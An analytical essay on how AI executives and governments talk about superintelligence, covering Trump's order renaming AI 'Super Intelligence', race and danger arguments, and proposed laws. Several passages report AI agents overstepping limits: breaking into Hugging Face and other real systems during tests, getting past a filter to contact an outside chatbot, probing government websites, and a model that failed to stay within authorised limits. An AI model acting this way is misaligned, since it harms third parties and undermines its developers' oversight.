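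People can have wide access to AI without sharing control of it. A billion people could use the same model every day while one company decided what it would do, much as people use a search engine without any say in how it ranks pages. Some of those people would also use a very capable system to hurt others, a risk that Altman mentions only in general terms.

Mark Zuckerberg also promises superintelligence to everyone, but as something personal. In a memo of June 2025, quoted in Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*, he set up a new laboratory under Wang to deliver "personal superintelligence for everyone". He argued that Meta was unusually well placed because it already made products for billions of people. *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026) quotes his claim that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves".

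Zuckerberg defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. It is hard to see how such an AI would remain a personal assistant. If it understood your interests better than you did, someone would have to decide whether it should follow your instructions or its own judgement. Wang wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are.

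In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that far outperform people at particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease, and stay within limits people set. This would avoid some of the problems that worry Wang. But a system that excels only at medicine, like a program that excels only at chess, is not a superintelligence in the usual sense, so the proposal avoids those problems partly by redefining the word.

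Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, goes furthest in the other direction. He told shareholders in June 2024 that AI would be 10,000 times as intelligent as people within about ten years, and that he was born to help bring this about. There is no scale of intelligence for checking his figure or Wang's figure of 1,000.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential". He has never liked the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" either, because they suggest a single point at which developers build something completely different. His October 2024 essay is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, while *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, is mostly about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination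 on how fast to develop AI, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei's proposals are consistent with his dislike of the word "singularity", because someone can think progress is too fast without believing in a threshold. They are harder to reconcile with what his company was doing. METR found in November that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast as before. According to The Insider, the company had said in June that slowing down would probably be good, but could make everyone less safe if it simply let the least careful developers catch up. That is a reasonable view of a race, but it also means that a company can call for a slowdown indefinitely without giving anything up, as long as its rivals don't agree to one.

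Each of these visions suits the company that offers it. Meta has billions of users to whom it could give personal assistants, Microsoft sells software to hospitals and other cautious institutions, and SoftBank needs investors who think on a very large scale. Anthropic presents itself as careful, which helps it more if people believe AI is dangerous.

### Whether warnings are advertisements

Critics have found promotion in both the hopeful and the frightening statements. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, mocks Altman's cheerfulness days after the break-in. Messer (2026), by contrast, writes in *The death of humanity* that everyone who predicts humanity's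 end "is selling you something". He then promises "the most magical age in human history", and people who sell AI have at least as much to gain from that promise.

A warning can promote a product because the same ability often makes a model both dangerous and useful. A customer who hears that a model can break into well-defended computers may reasonably conclude that it is also good at finding faults in the customer's own software. In a lecture published in *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) said that to think AI is without risk would be "an act of hubris or insanity", and then that building it is one of the best ways for our species to advance. The warning and the promise are consistent because both depend on AI being very powerful.

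Critics also say that warnings lead to rules that favour large companies. Suppose a government requires $5 million of safety testing for every new model. A company with $50 billion in revenue could easily afford this, while a start-up with $10 million would have to spend half its money. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not have this effect, so whether regulation protects incumbents depends on how legislators write it.

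Clark's analogy gives the critics some support. He told the BBC that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", and compared it to the early oil industry. Mint's *AI needs brake pedal* quotes him as saying that society responded to oil with rules that gave people confidence in the industry and its benefits. An industry that people trust can usually sell more. Clark may therefore want regulation partly because it would help companies like his, though the regulation could still be good.

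Some people called the break-in at Hugging Face a marketing stunt, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This is very hard to believe, because few companies would stage an event that made them look careless and possibly exposed them to prosecution. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only days later, after law enforcement had been alerted, that its own agent was responsible. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems, told Live Science that he blamed "incompetence on both sides", because nobody had sealed off the test properly.

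Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs only after OpenAI's disclosure had made silence riskier. It found three runs in which its models had also broken into real systems. Announcing this was still poor advertising, because it showed customers that Anthropic had failed to contain its models and had not noticed at the time.

### What the pauses cost

Companies have also delayed their work, possibly at a financial cost. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, an agent in a training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. At the end of the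 month, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Shivam cites figures showing that the gap between OpenAI's releases has shrunk from more than 400 days to under 100, so a two-week pause is a significant delay, at least a seventh of the usual wait. In July, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, had described the industry's problem by writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, OpenAI briefly stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals.

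OpenAI was under pressure to pause, however. Three days after it disclosed its part in the break-in, two members of Congress introduced a bill to make companies build emergency off-switches. The Associated Press linked the September pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Like an airline that grounds its planes after an engine fails, OpenAI was acting responsibly but also had lawyers, insurers and regulators to think about. The pauses show that it took its failures seriously, but they are weak evidence that it would slow down for a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment.

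The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, before the public had the model. But OpenAI also had a business reason to shelve it, since few customers want an assistant that does things they have not authorised. None of these decisions shows whether Altman believes that the singularity has begun, because a person can fear that a model will break into other people's computers without expecting it to design its own successor.

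Meta makes a similar case for itself. In a follow-up post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang said he was proud that Meta had delayed the launch of its model Muse "for months" on safety grounds. He added that Zuckerberg had asked every laboratory, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of its computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. If everyone agreed, this would slow self-improvement considerably. Meta would probably give up less than its rivals, because it has billions of users to serve.

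Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of Wang's first post but noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so, as Common Dreams reports. Wang also called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable, as critics of the industry have for years. If he is right, Meta could choose to stop training more powerful models, and he should explain why it doesn't.

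### Two declarations compared

Altman's "in the singularity" and Clark's "the singularity is here" are similar enough to judge by the same tests for telling a forecast from promotion.

Neither declaration can be tested against a future date, because both men say the event has already happened. Clark also expects the pace of "science as a whole" to speed up in the coming years, as Asianet Newsable quotes him. That forecast could prove wrong, but it gives no measure or amount, so almost any good year for science would fit it. His figure of $44 trillion for US output comes from an extreme scenario, not a prediction.

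Clark and Altman both help run companies that gain if investors believe them, and neither would lose much by being wrong. Clark asked for rules that would restrict Anthropic, which is some evidence that he is sincere, though the same rules would restrict its competitors. Altman admitted that serious problems with safety and jobs remained, but this did not commit OpenAI to anything. Both declarations are promotion and are almost useless as forecasts.

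Both men have made more specific forecasts elsewhere. Altman's date of March 2028 is definite, though "a significant fraction" of research could mean a tenth or a half. Clark's odds on an AI system that trains a more powerful successor with no human involvement are clearer. In May he gave 2027 only a 30 per cent chance, but he revised his odds in October and now thinks it is the most likely year, according to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026).

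Clark changed his mind because of advances in mathematics and a new test called TasteVal. Researchers gave 20 models eight problems in AI development and asked them to propose experiments, which the same programming agent ran for every model. They compared the models with 24 human experts. The best models had doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025, measured by how little computing power they needed to reach a given result. Clark cited this figure, but the doubling time was over 14 months when measured by the quality of the final result. His forecast also depends on models choosing problems worth studying and training new AI systems, which the test did not require.

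Clark has explained why he revised his forecast, and the new one could prove wrong by the end of 2027. By then, people inside the laboratories will know whether any system has trained a better successor unaided, but the public will know only if a company announces it or if outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed can observe it and are free to report it.

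## How governments speak of superintelligence

Governments were promising thinking machines well before OpenAI or DeepMind existed. They usually speak of national strength, saying that their country will lead the world or will fall behind unless it acts. We can compare the older promises with what happened.

### Two earlier visions

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Engineers had distinguished earlier generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips, but the fifth would be distinguished by its ability to reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. At a conference in Tokyo the previous October, the planners had set targets such as machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy, leaving the rest to human translators.

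The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules, such as that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the computer works out what follows. Researchers at a new institute in Tokyo designed machines that could draw many such conclusions at once. By 1992 these machines worked, but they could not translate or converse as the planners had hoped. The ministry had spent more than $400 million, and it gave the software away. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast that customers had little reason to buy specialised ones.

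Japan's vision probably had more effect abroad. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry. Britain responded with its own research programme, Alvey, and fear of Japan helped the Reagan administration win support for its Strategic Computing Initiative. The forecast that prompted this spending failed. The Japanese planners were right that people would one day talk to computers, but the systems that made this possible decades later had learned from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote.

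*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002) was more ambitious and harder to test. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited it for the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, after a workshop in December 2001. The contributors expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to merge. They predicted that within 10 to 20 years, fast connections between brains and machines would transform factory work, and human bodies would become more durable and easier to repair. They thought the century might end in world peace and universal prosperity. The report includes two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence.

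By the end of the twenty years, in 2022, a few dozen paralysed people had used experimental brain implants to move cursors or robotic arms. This was real progress, but the implants had not transformed any factories. Congress established a nanotechnology programme by law in 2003 but never created anything comparable for the merger of the four fields. Experts advising the European Commission answered the Americans in 2004 with their own plan. They preferred engineering *for* the mind to engineering *of* the mind, meaning technology that would help people think without rebuilding them. Both groups had the same science, so they must have imagined different futures largely because they wanted different things.

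### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

Donald Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the plan called for removing "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership. Like the older national strategies that Bareis and Katzenbach studied, the plan presents AI as a revolution that the country has to lead before others do. This argument assumes only that AI is valuable and that a rival might get more of it. A government could make the same argument about shipbuilding, so the plan is poor evidence that officials expected machines to improve themselves.

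The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, comes closer to the idea of a feedback loop. In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump (2025) wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The Department of Energy was to bring together supercomputers, scientific data and the national laboratories in what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In such a loop, an AI system might propose a new battery material, a robotic laboratory might make and test it, and the system would use the result to choose the next material.

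The AI system gets better at finding battery materials, not at AI research, so the mission would contribute to recursive self-improvement only if some of its discoveries led to better chips or AI models. The department aimed to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which requires growth of about 7 per cent a year. That would be a great achievement, but much slower than an intelligence explosion. It will also be hard to tell whether the department has succeeded, because there is no agreed unit for scientific productivity.

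### Executive Order 14434

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government. The word can mean fake, but in "artificial intelligence" it only means made by people, as it does in "artificial light".

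A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints in full. As far as the law allows, departments and agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", a phrase the order does not explain.

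Trump's reason for the name is that the most advanced systems do much more than the founders of the field imagined. He writes that they increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". But the order applies the name to more than those systems, giving "Super Intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gave to "artificial intelligence".

That definition, in the U.S. Code (15 U.S.C. § 9401), covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", if these influence a real or virtual environment. The system has to take in information about its surroundings, turn it into a model automatically, and use the model to work out options. A modern spam filter seems to fit, which would mean that the executive branch's term "Super Intelligence" has covered spam filters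 since 29 September 2026. People give the filter the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox, it learns from past messages which words and senders usually indicate junk, and it predicts whether a new message is junk.

The order doesn't require agencies to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or earlier presidential orders. Arnold & Porter's guide for companies, *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that the order changes no statute, puts no duties on private parties and sets no penalties. It still advises companies to word bids and filings carefully, because the executive branch has said it won't acknowledge the old terms. Companies may want to keep "artificial intelligence" when they cite existing laws or contracts, so a contractor could easily end up using both names for the same software in one document.

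Hindustan Times reports that the change was meant to improve public opinion of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. If that was the purpose, the order is plainly promotion, since an administration that wants AI to expand would gain from a friendlier public. But the new name is a strange choice for reassuring people, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made it famous as the name of a danger. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it "an existing term of art", and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) points out that it already had a different meaning.

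### The missing definition

Trump also gave Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Kratsios had to say whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and which other laws would need amending. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, published by Mondaq, the law firm Wiley suggests that the changes could affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind much federal AI research. It also warns that federal terms may come to differ from those in state laws and international standards.

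The definition is hard to write because it has to reflect the abilities that Trump describes at the start of the order. These include amplifying human ingenuity and opening up new forms of creativity, which simple tools such as pencils also do. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'*, the White House wanted a definition that reflects a "continuously advancing technological frontier". If legislators took that literally, an unchanged system could count as Super Intelligence in 2026 but not in 2028, because better systems had come out. This narrower definition would also leave agencies without an official name for the spam filter, since they could no longer call it Super Intelligence and would still be under orders not to call it AI.

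The deadline was 28 November. No draft was public by early December, but Kratsios may still have delivered one, because the order doesn't say whether the proposal has to be published. Only Congress can make the proposal law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both houses, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress may well want a better definition of advanced AI, but its Democratic majority has little reason to adopt a Republican president's name for it.

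### The Super Intelligence Force and the SEC

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", days after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* (Republic World) names four officials who lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer directly to the president and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

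The Force is supposed to keep America dominant in the field and to oversee the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure. Trump wrote that many people believe the technology will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. He named none of these people and gave no date, so the remark is useless as a forecast. The Force's first known work has been narrower than its name suggests. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December members of the administration's "AI task force", presumably the same body, met six companies to set dates for the voluntary White House Accord's safety controls on the most advanced models.

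Trump then tried to extend the new name beyond the government. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", and he called his own term "highly accepted". On 28 November, the day Kratsios's draft was due, he complained about a Fox News presenter who kept using the old term instead of his. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes him as claiming that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC regulates what companies tell investors, not what presenters say on television, so even such a rule would not have applied to her.

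The September order does not bind the SEC, because it covers executive agencies and not independent regulators, according to the Tamil newspaper Maalaimalar's *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?*. It adds that the SEC had proposed no rule and made no statement by the evening after Trump's post. In a Bloomberg report, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) sets out what the SEC could do:

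- It could issue guidance, and its staff could question companies that use the old term in their filings.
- It could use its power to define terms, and tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors.
- It could write a binding rule, which would probably require a formal process and an analysis of what the change would cost companies.

Guidance would be the easiest option, but a company could ignore it if it was willing to argue with the SEC's staff. A binding rule could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things. The SEC lost a similar case in 2014, when a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies declare when their products had not been found to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges objected that the rule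 forced companies to describe their own products in morally loaded terms. "Super" is also a loaded term, and many of the companies required to use it could reasonably say it was false.

Trump's rule would also work against the SEC's main purpose of protecting investors from misleading claims. A retailer that used simple software to predict how many umbrellas to order might have to tell its shareholders that it relied on Super Intelligence. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI.

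### What one name for everything hides

When one term covers both a spam filter and a machine that outthinks all of humanity, people can no longer use it to ask whether such a machine exists. If a senator asks an official whether the United States has superintelligence, the official can truthfully say yes even if the country has only spam filters. People who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence do not want to ban spam filters, but a ban on Super Intelligence would do so under the official definition. Their opponents could use this to make the proposal sound absurd without discussing the danger.

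The official definition is also too narrow in one respect. It covers only systems that work towards objectives people have defined, but one of the main fears about superintelligence is that it would pursue its own.

| System | Superintelligence in the usual sense? | "Super Intelligence" under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter that learns from past messages | No | Yes |
| A chess program that beats every living player | No | Yes |
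| A machine far better than people at nearly everything, pursuing goals people gave it | Yes | Yes |
| The same machine, pursuing goals of its own | Yes | Arguably not |

A lawyer could reply that people must have given the last machine some objective at the start, and that this is enough. That may be right, but it is odd that a spam filter is a clearer case of Super Intelligence than the machine in Bostrom's book.

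In conversation, people can often work out from context what an official means by "Super Intelligence". Context is less help with laws and statistics, which have to be clear to readers who weren't there. Suppose an agency reports 500 incidents involving Super Intelligence in a year. In 498 of them a chatbot gave wrong answers about benefits, and in the other two a model broke out of a test. Readers would learn almost nothing from the total about the two incidents that matter most, and if the total fell to 300 the next year, the number of breakouts could still have risen from two to twenty.

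The older term, "artificial intelligence", was also very broad, but people could say "superintelligence" when they meant something more. Officials now use that word so broadly that it no longer makes the distinction. Legislators can still be precise by naming what a system does. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, was reworking a bill to include disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Lawyers could dispute what counts as "little", but the definition describes something inspectors could look for.

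The new name has not caught on much outside the government. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology has said it is changing its wording, but Hindustan Times reports that the term has otherwise failed to find acceptance. A sociotechnical imaginary has to be shared, and a president who orders his officials to use a word cannot also order the public to share the hope behind it.

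### Other governments

In November 2023, the United States, the EU, Britain, China, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration, which accepts in general terms that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. However, their own plans and laws describe quite different futures.

The EU writes most about limits. Its AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", which would include a machine whose goals nobody had written down. The Act puts extra duties on the developers of very capable general models. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks to watch for. This is one of the few places where a major law comes close to describing recursive self-improvement, though it does not use the word "superintelligence".

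Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021 said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of AGI whose goals do not match human goals. Few governments had said anything similar by then, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. By January 2025, when the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, the emphasis had moved to economic growth and to having Britain make AI as well as buy it. The next month, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name had a political purpose, but it also accurately reflected the institute's plan to concentrate on crime and national security.

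China's plans are mostly about using AI. Its 2017 development plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are easier to check than "dominance", though the results depend heavily on how officials count adoption. China's government also sees AI as more than a tool for industry, and worry about runaway AI is not confined to the United States. A safety framework that a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2024 warns that AI might in future gather resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

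Japan has kept some of the ambition of its Fifth Generation project but allowed much more time to achieve it. One goal of its Moonshot research programme, begun in 2020, is to have robots by 2050 that learn for themselves, "evolve in intelligence" and act alongside people. This resembles recursive self-improvement only loosely, because a robot can learn from experience without getting better at designing robots. Japan's AI law of May 2025 promotes research and use, and sets no penalties for companies. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, is stricter and puts duties on companies whose "high-impact" AI affects people's lives or rights, for example in medicine, hiring and lending. The South Korean government also wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

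The Gulf states also express their ambitions mostly as rankings. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and aims to be a world leader in the field by 2031. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aimed to place the country among the top 15 by 2030, train 20,000 specialists and attract about $20 billion of investment. Rankings are awkward to promise because they depend on how other countries perform. If the United States and China keep the first two places, South Korea will be competing with at least one other country for third.

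All of these documents describe AI as something the country must master, and none uses "superintelligence" as the official term for AI as a whole. They are a poor guide to what the governments do, because a strategy is easy to write and a warning in a safety framework may not affect which data centres get built.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that the Commission expected AI to "approach human reasoning" in 2026. When the EU negotiated its current budget, she said, people had thought this would happen only around 2050. She used this change to argue that events can overtake a seven-year budget.

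The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind von der Leyen's statement. The group said the Commission had relied on remarks by the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, Altman and Huang. Dozens of scientists then signed an open letter in November 2025 asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, which they believed repeated the industry's marketing.

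If the group's account is right, the criticism is fair. The three men know a great deal about AI, but all of them gain when governments believe it will soon become far more powerful. The Commission also has its own scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, and could have looked at surveys of researchers. In the largest, from 2023, the combined forecast of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That is close to 2050, the date von der Leyen said was outdated. However, doing every task better than people is much harder than approaching human reasoning, so the survey does not directly contradict her.

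The forecast has also proved more accurate than its critics might have expected. In 2026, AI systems helped settle mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, so it is hard to say that they fall well short of human reasoning in mathematics. But they remained much worse than people at choosing what to research. The word "approach" is vague enough that von der Leyen could claim she was right and the scientists could deny it. Even if she was right, the Commission had not done the work needed to have good reason to believe her. A government that takes its forecasts from the companies it regulates may get one right by luck, but it has no way to tell when those companies are wrong.

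## What the vision has changed in policy

A government can talk about superintelligence and then do what it would have done anyway. To show that the vision caused a measure, and didn't just accompany it, we would want to find some of the following:

- The legal text contains something that makes little sense without the idea, such as a rule about AI that automates AI research.
- Officials acted after they came across the idea and before anything else gave them a reason to act.
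- Officials gave the idea as their reason. This is the weakest evidence, because politicians tend to give whatever reasons will persuade people.

Trade rivalry, ordinary security worries, lobbying and actual incidents can also lead to rules about AI. In 2019, the United States restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on national security grounds, which didn't require anyone to believe in superintelligence. Such a belief may not be needed to explain restrictions on selling other technology to China either.

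### The race argument

Some people argue that whoever first has self-improving AI will gain a lasting lead, so a state must hurry. This argument has four premises:

- AI will soon be able to improve itself faster and faster.
- Whoever gets there first will stay ahead.
- A rival will get there if we don't.
- Whoever gets there first will be able to control what they have built.

Even if AI improves itself faster and faster, the leading country may not stay ahead. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead of China. In both countries, the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After 18 months, American AI is twice as capable as Chinese AI, and five months after that it is seven times as capable. But China will still reach each level only six months after the United States does, unless someone stops it. To stay ahead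 for good, the United States would have to use its brief advantage to stop China, perhaps by sabotaging its data centres, which is a much more dangerous policy than hurrying.

People who want to race to build advanced AI often cite the Manhattan Project as a model. The project tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own only four years later. Spies could steal an AI model more completely than a bomb design, because the model's weights are a file that anyone with enough chips can run.

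A crash programme might also start a race. China's published plans are mostly about using AI in industry, but its government might change them if it saw the United States trying to gain permanent superiority. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would probably sabotage any state's attempt to monopolise superintelligence.

Finally, if nobody can control the machine, there is no advantage in being the first to build it.

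### What the race argument has changed

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, which it described as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the Commission gave very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Congress did not create the programme. When Trump ordered the Genesis Mission a year after the recommendation, he compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its aim was to speed up science, not to acquire AGI.

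Controls on chip exports have had much larger effects. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing concerns about weapons, military modernisation and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This is a race argument, but it works just as well for someone who thinks AI will never improve itself. Rivalry and security are probably enough to explain the controls, as they were for the restrictions on Huawei.

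The vision may have had more influence on a rule issued in Biden's last week in office, which also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China if the US government got 25 per cent of the revenue. He probably would not have agreed to those terms if he thought that chips would decide a permanent contest for world power.

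The Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The move also had a more immediate cause. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that the administration had been trying to close loopholes since Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia that month over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

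Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators say further restrictions will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent partly confirmed this when he said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Controls can therefore delay a rival while giving it a reason to replace American chips with its own.

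Supporters of the race argument have also used it against state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) claims that promises of AGI helped motivate the ban, but it doesn't show what legislators were thinking. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it. The ban also covered simple software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job. Companies had a financial reason to support it, since following one set of rules costs less than following fifty. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

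Trump returned to the idea in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the race with America's adversaries as a reason. But he spoke of supremacy in AI generally, which a country could want for its trade or its army without expecting an intelligence explosion.

### The danger argument

Others argue that if machines may soon escape human control permanently, governments should act before they have proof. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen quoted it to the European Parliament that September.

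In a review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) treat her speech as a sign that stories of catastrophe already influence policy. The speech cannot have prompted the EU's AI Act, because the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021 and the Parliament had voted on its own version three months before she spoke. The danger argument might have influenced the extra duties for very capable general models, which negotiators agreed on that December. But ChatGPT's release had also given them a reason to add rules for general models, which the Commission's original proposal barely covered.

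Bareis and colleagues also credit the circle around JD Vance, including Marc Andreessen, with making existential risk central to American policy. This seems wrong, since Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Andreessen has campaigned against safety rules. Both men believe that AI will be enormously powerful, but they do not share the fear that it threatens humanity's survival.

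The danger argument had a more direct effect in California. CAIS helped draft SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing for the largest models, made their developers liable for some harms and created an oversight board. The bill aimed to reduce the risk from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

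A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. SB 53 is probably the best example of the vision leading to a binding law, because it explicitly covers loss of control and Newsom signed it almost ten months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Lobbying by AI companies helps explain why the law is weaker than SB 1047, but it doesn't explain why California passed it.

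The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from researchers at AI companies, asks governments only to prepare ways of slowing development. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely could reasonably sign it as a precaution.

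### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

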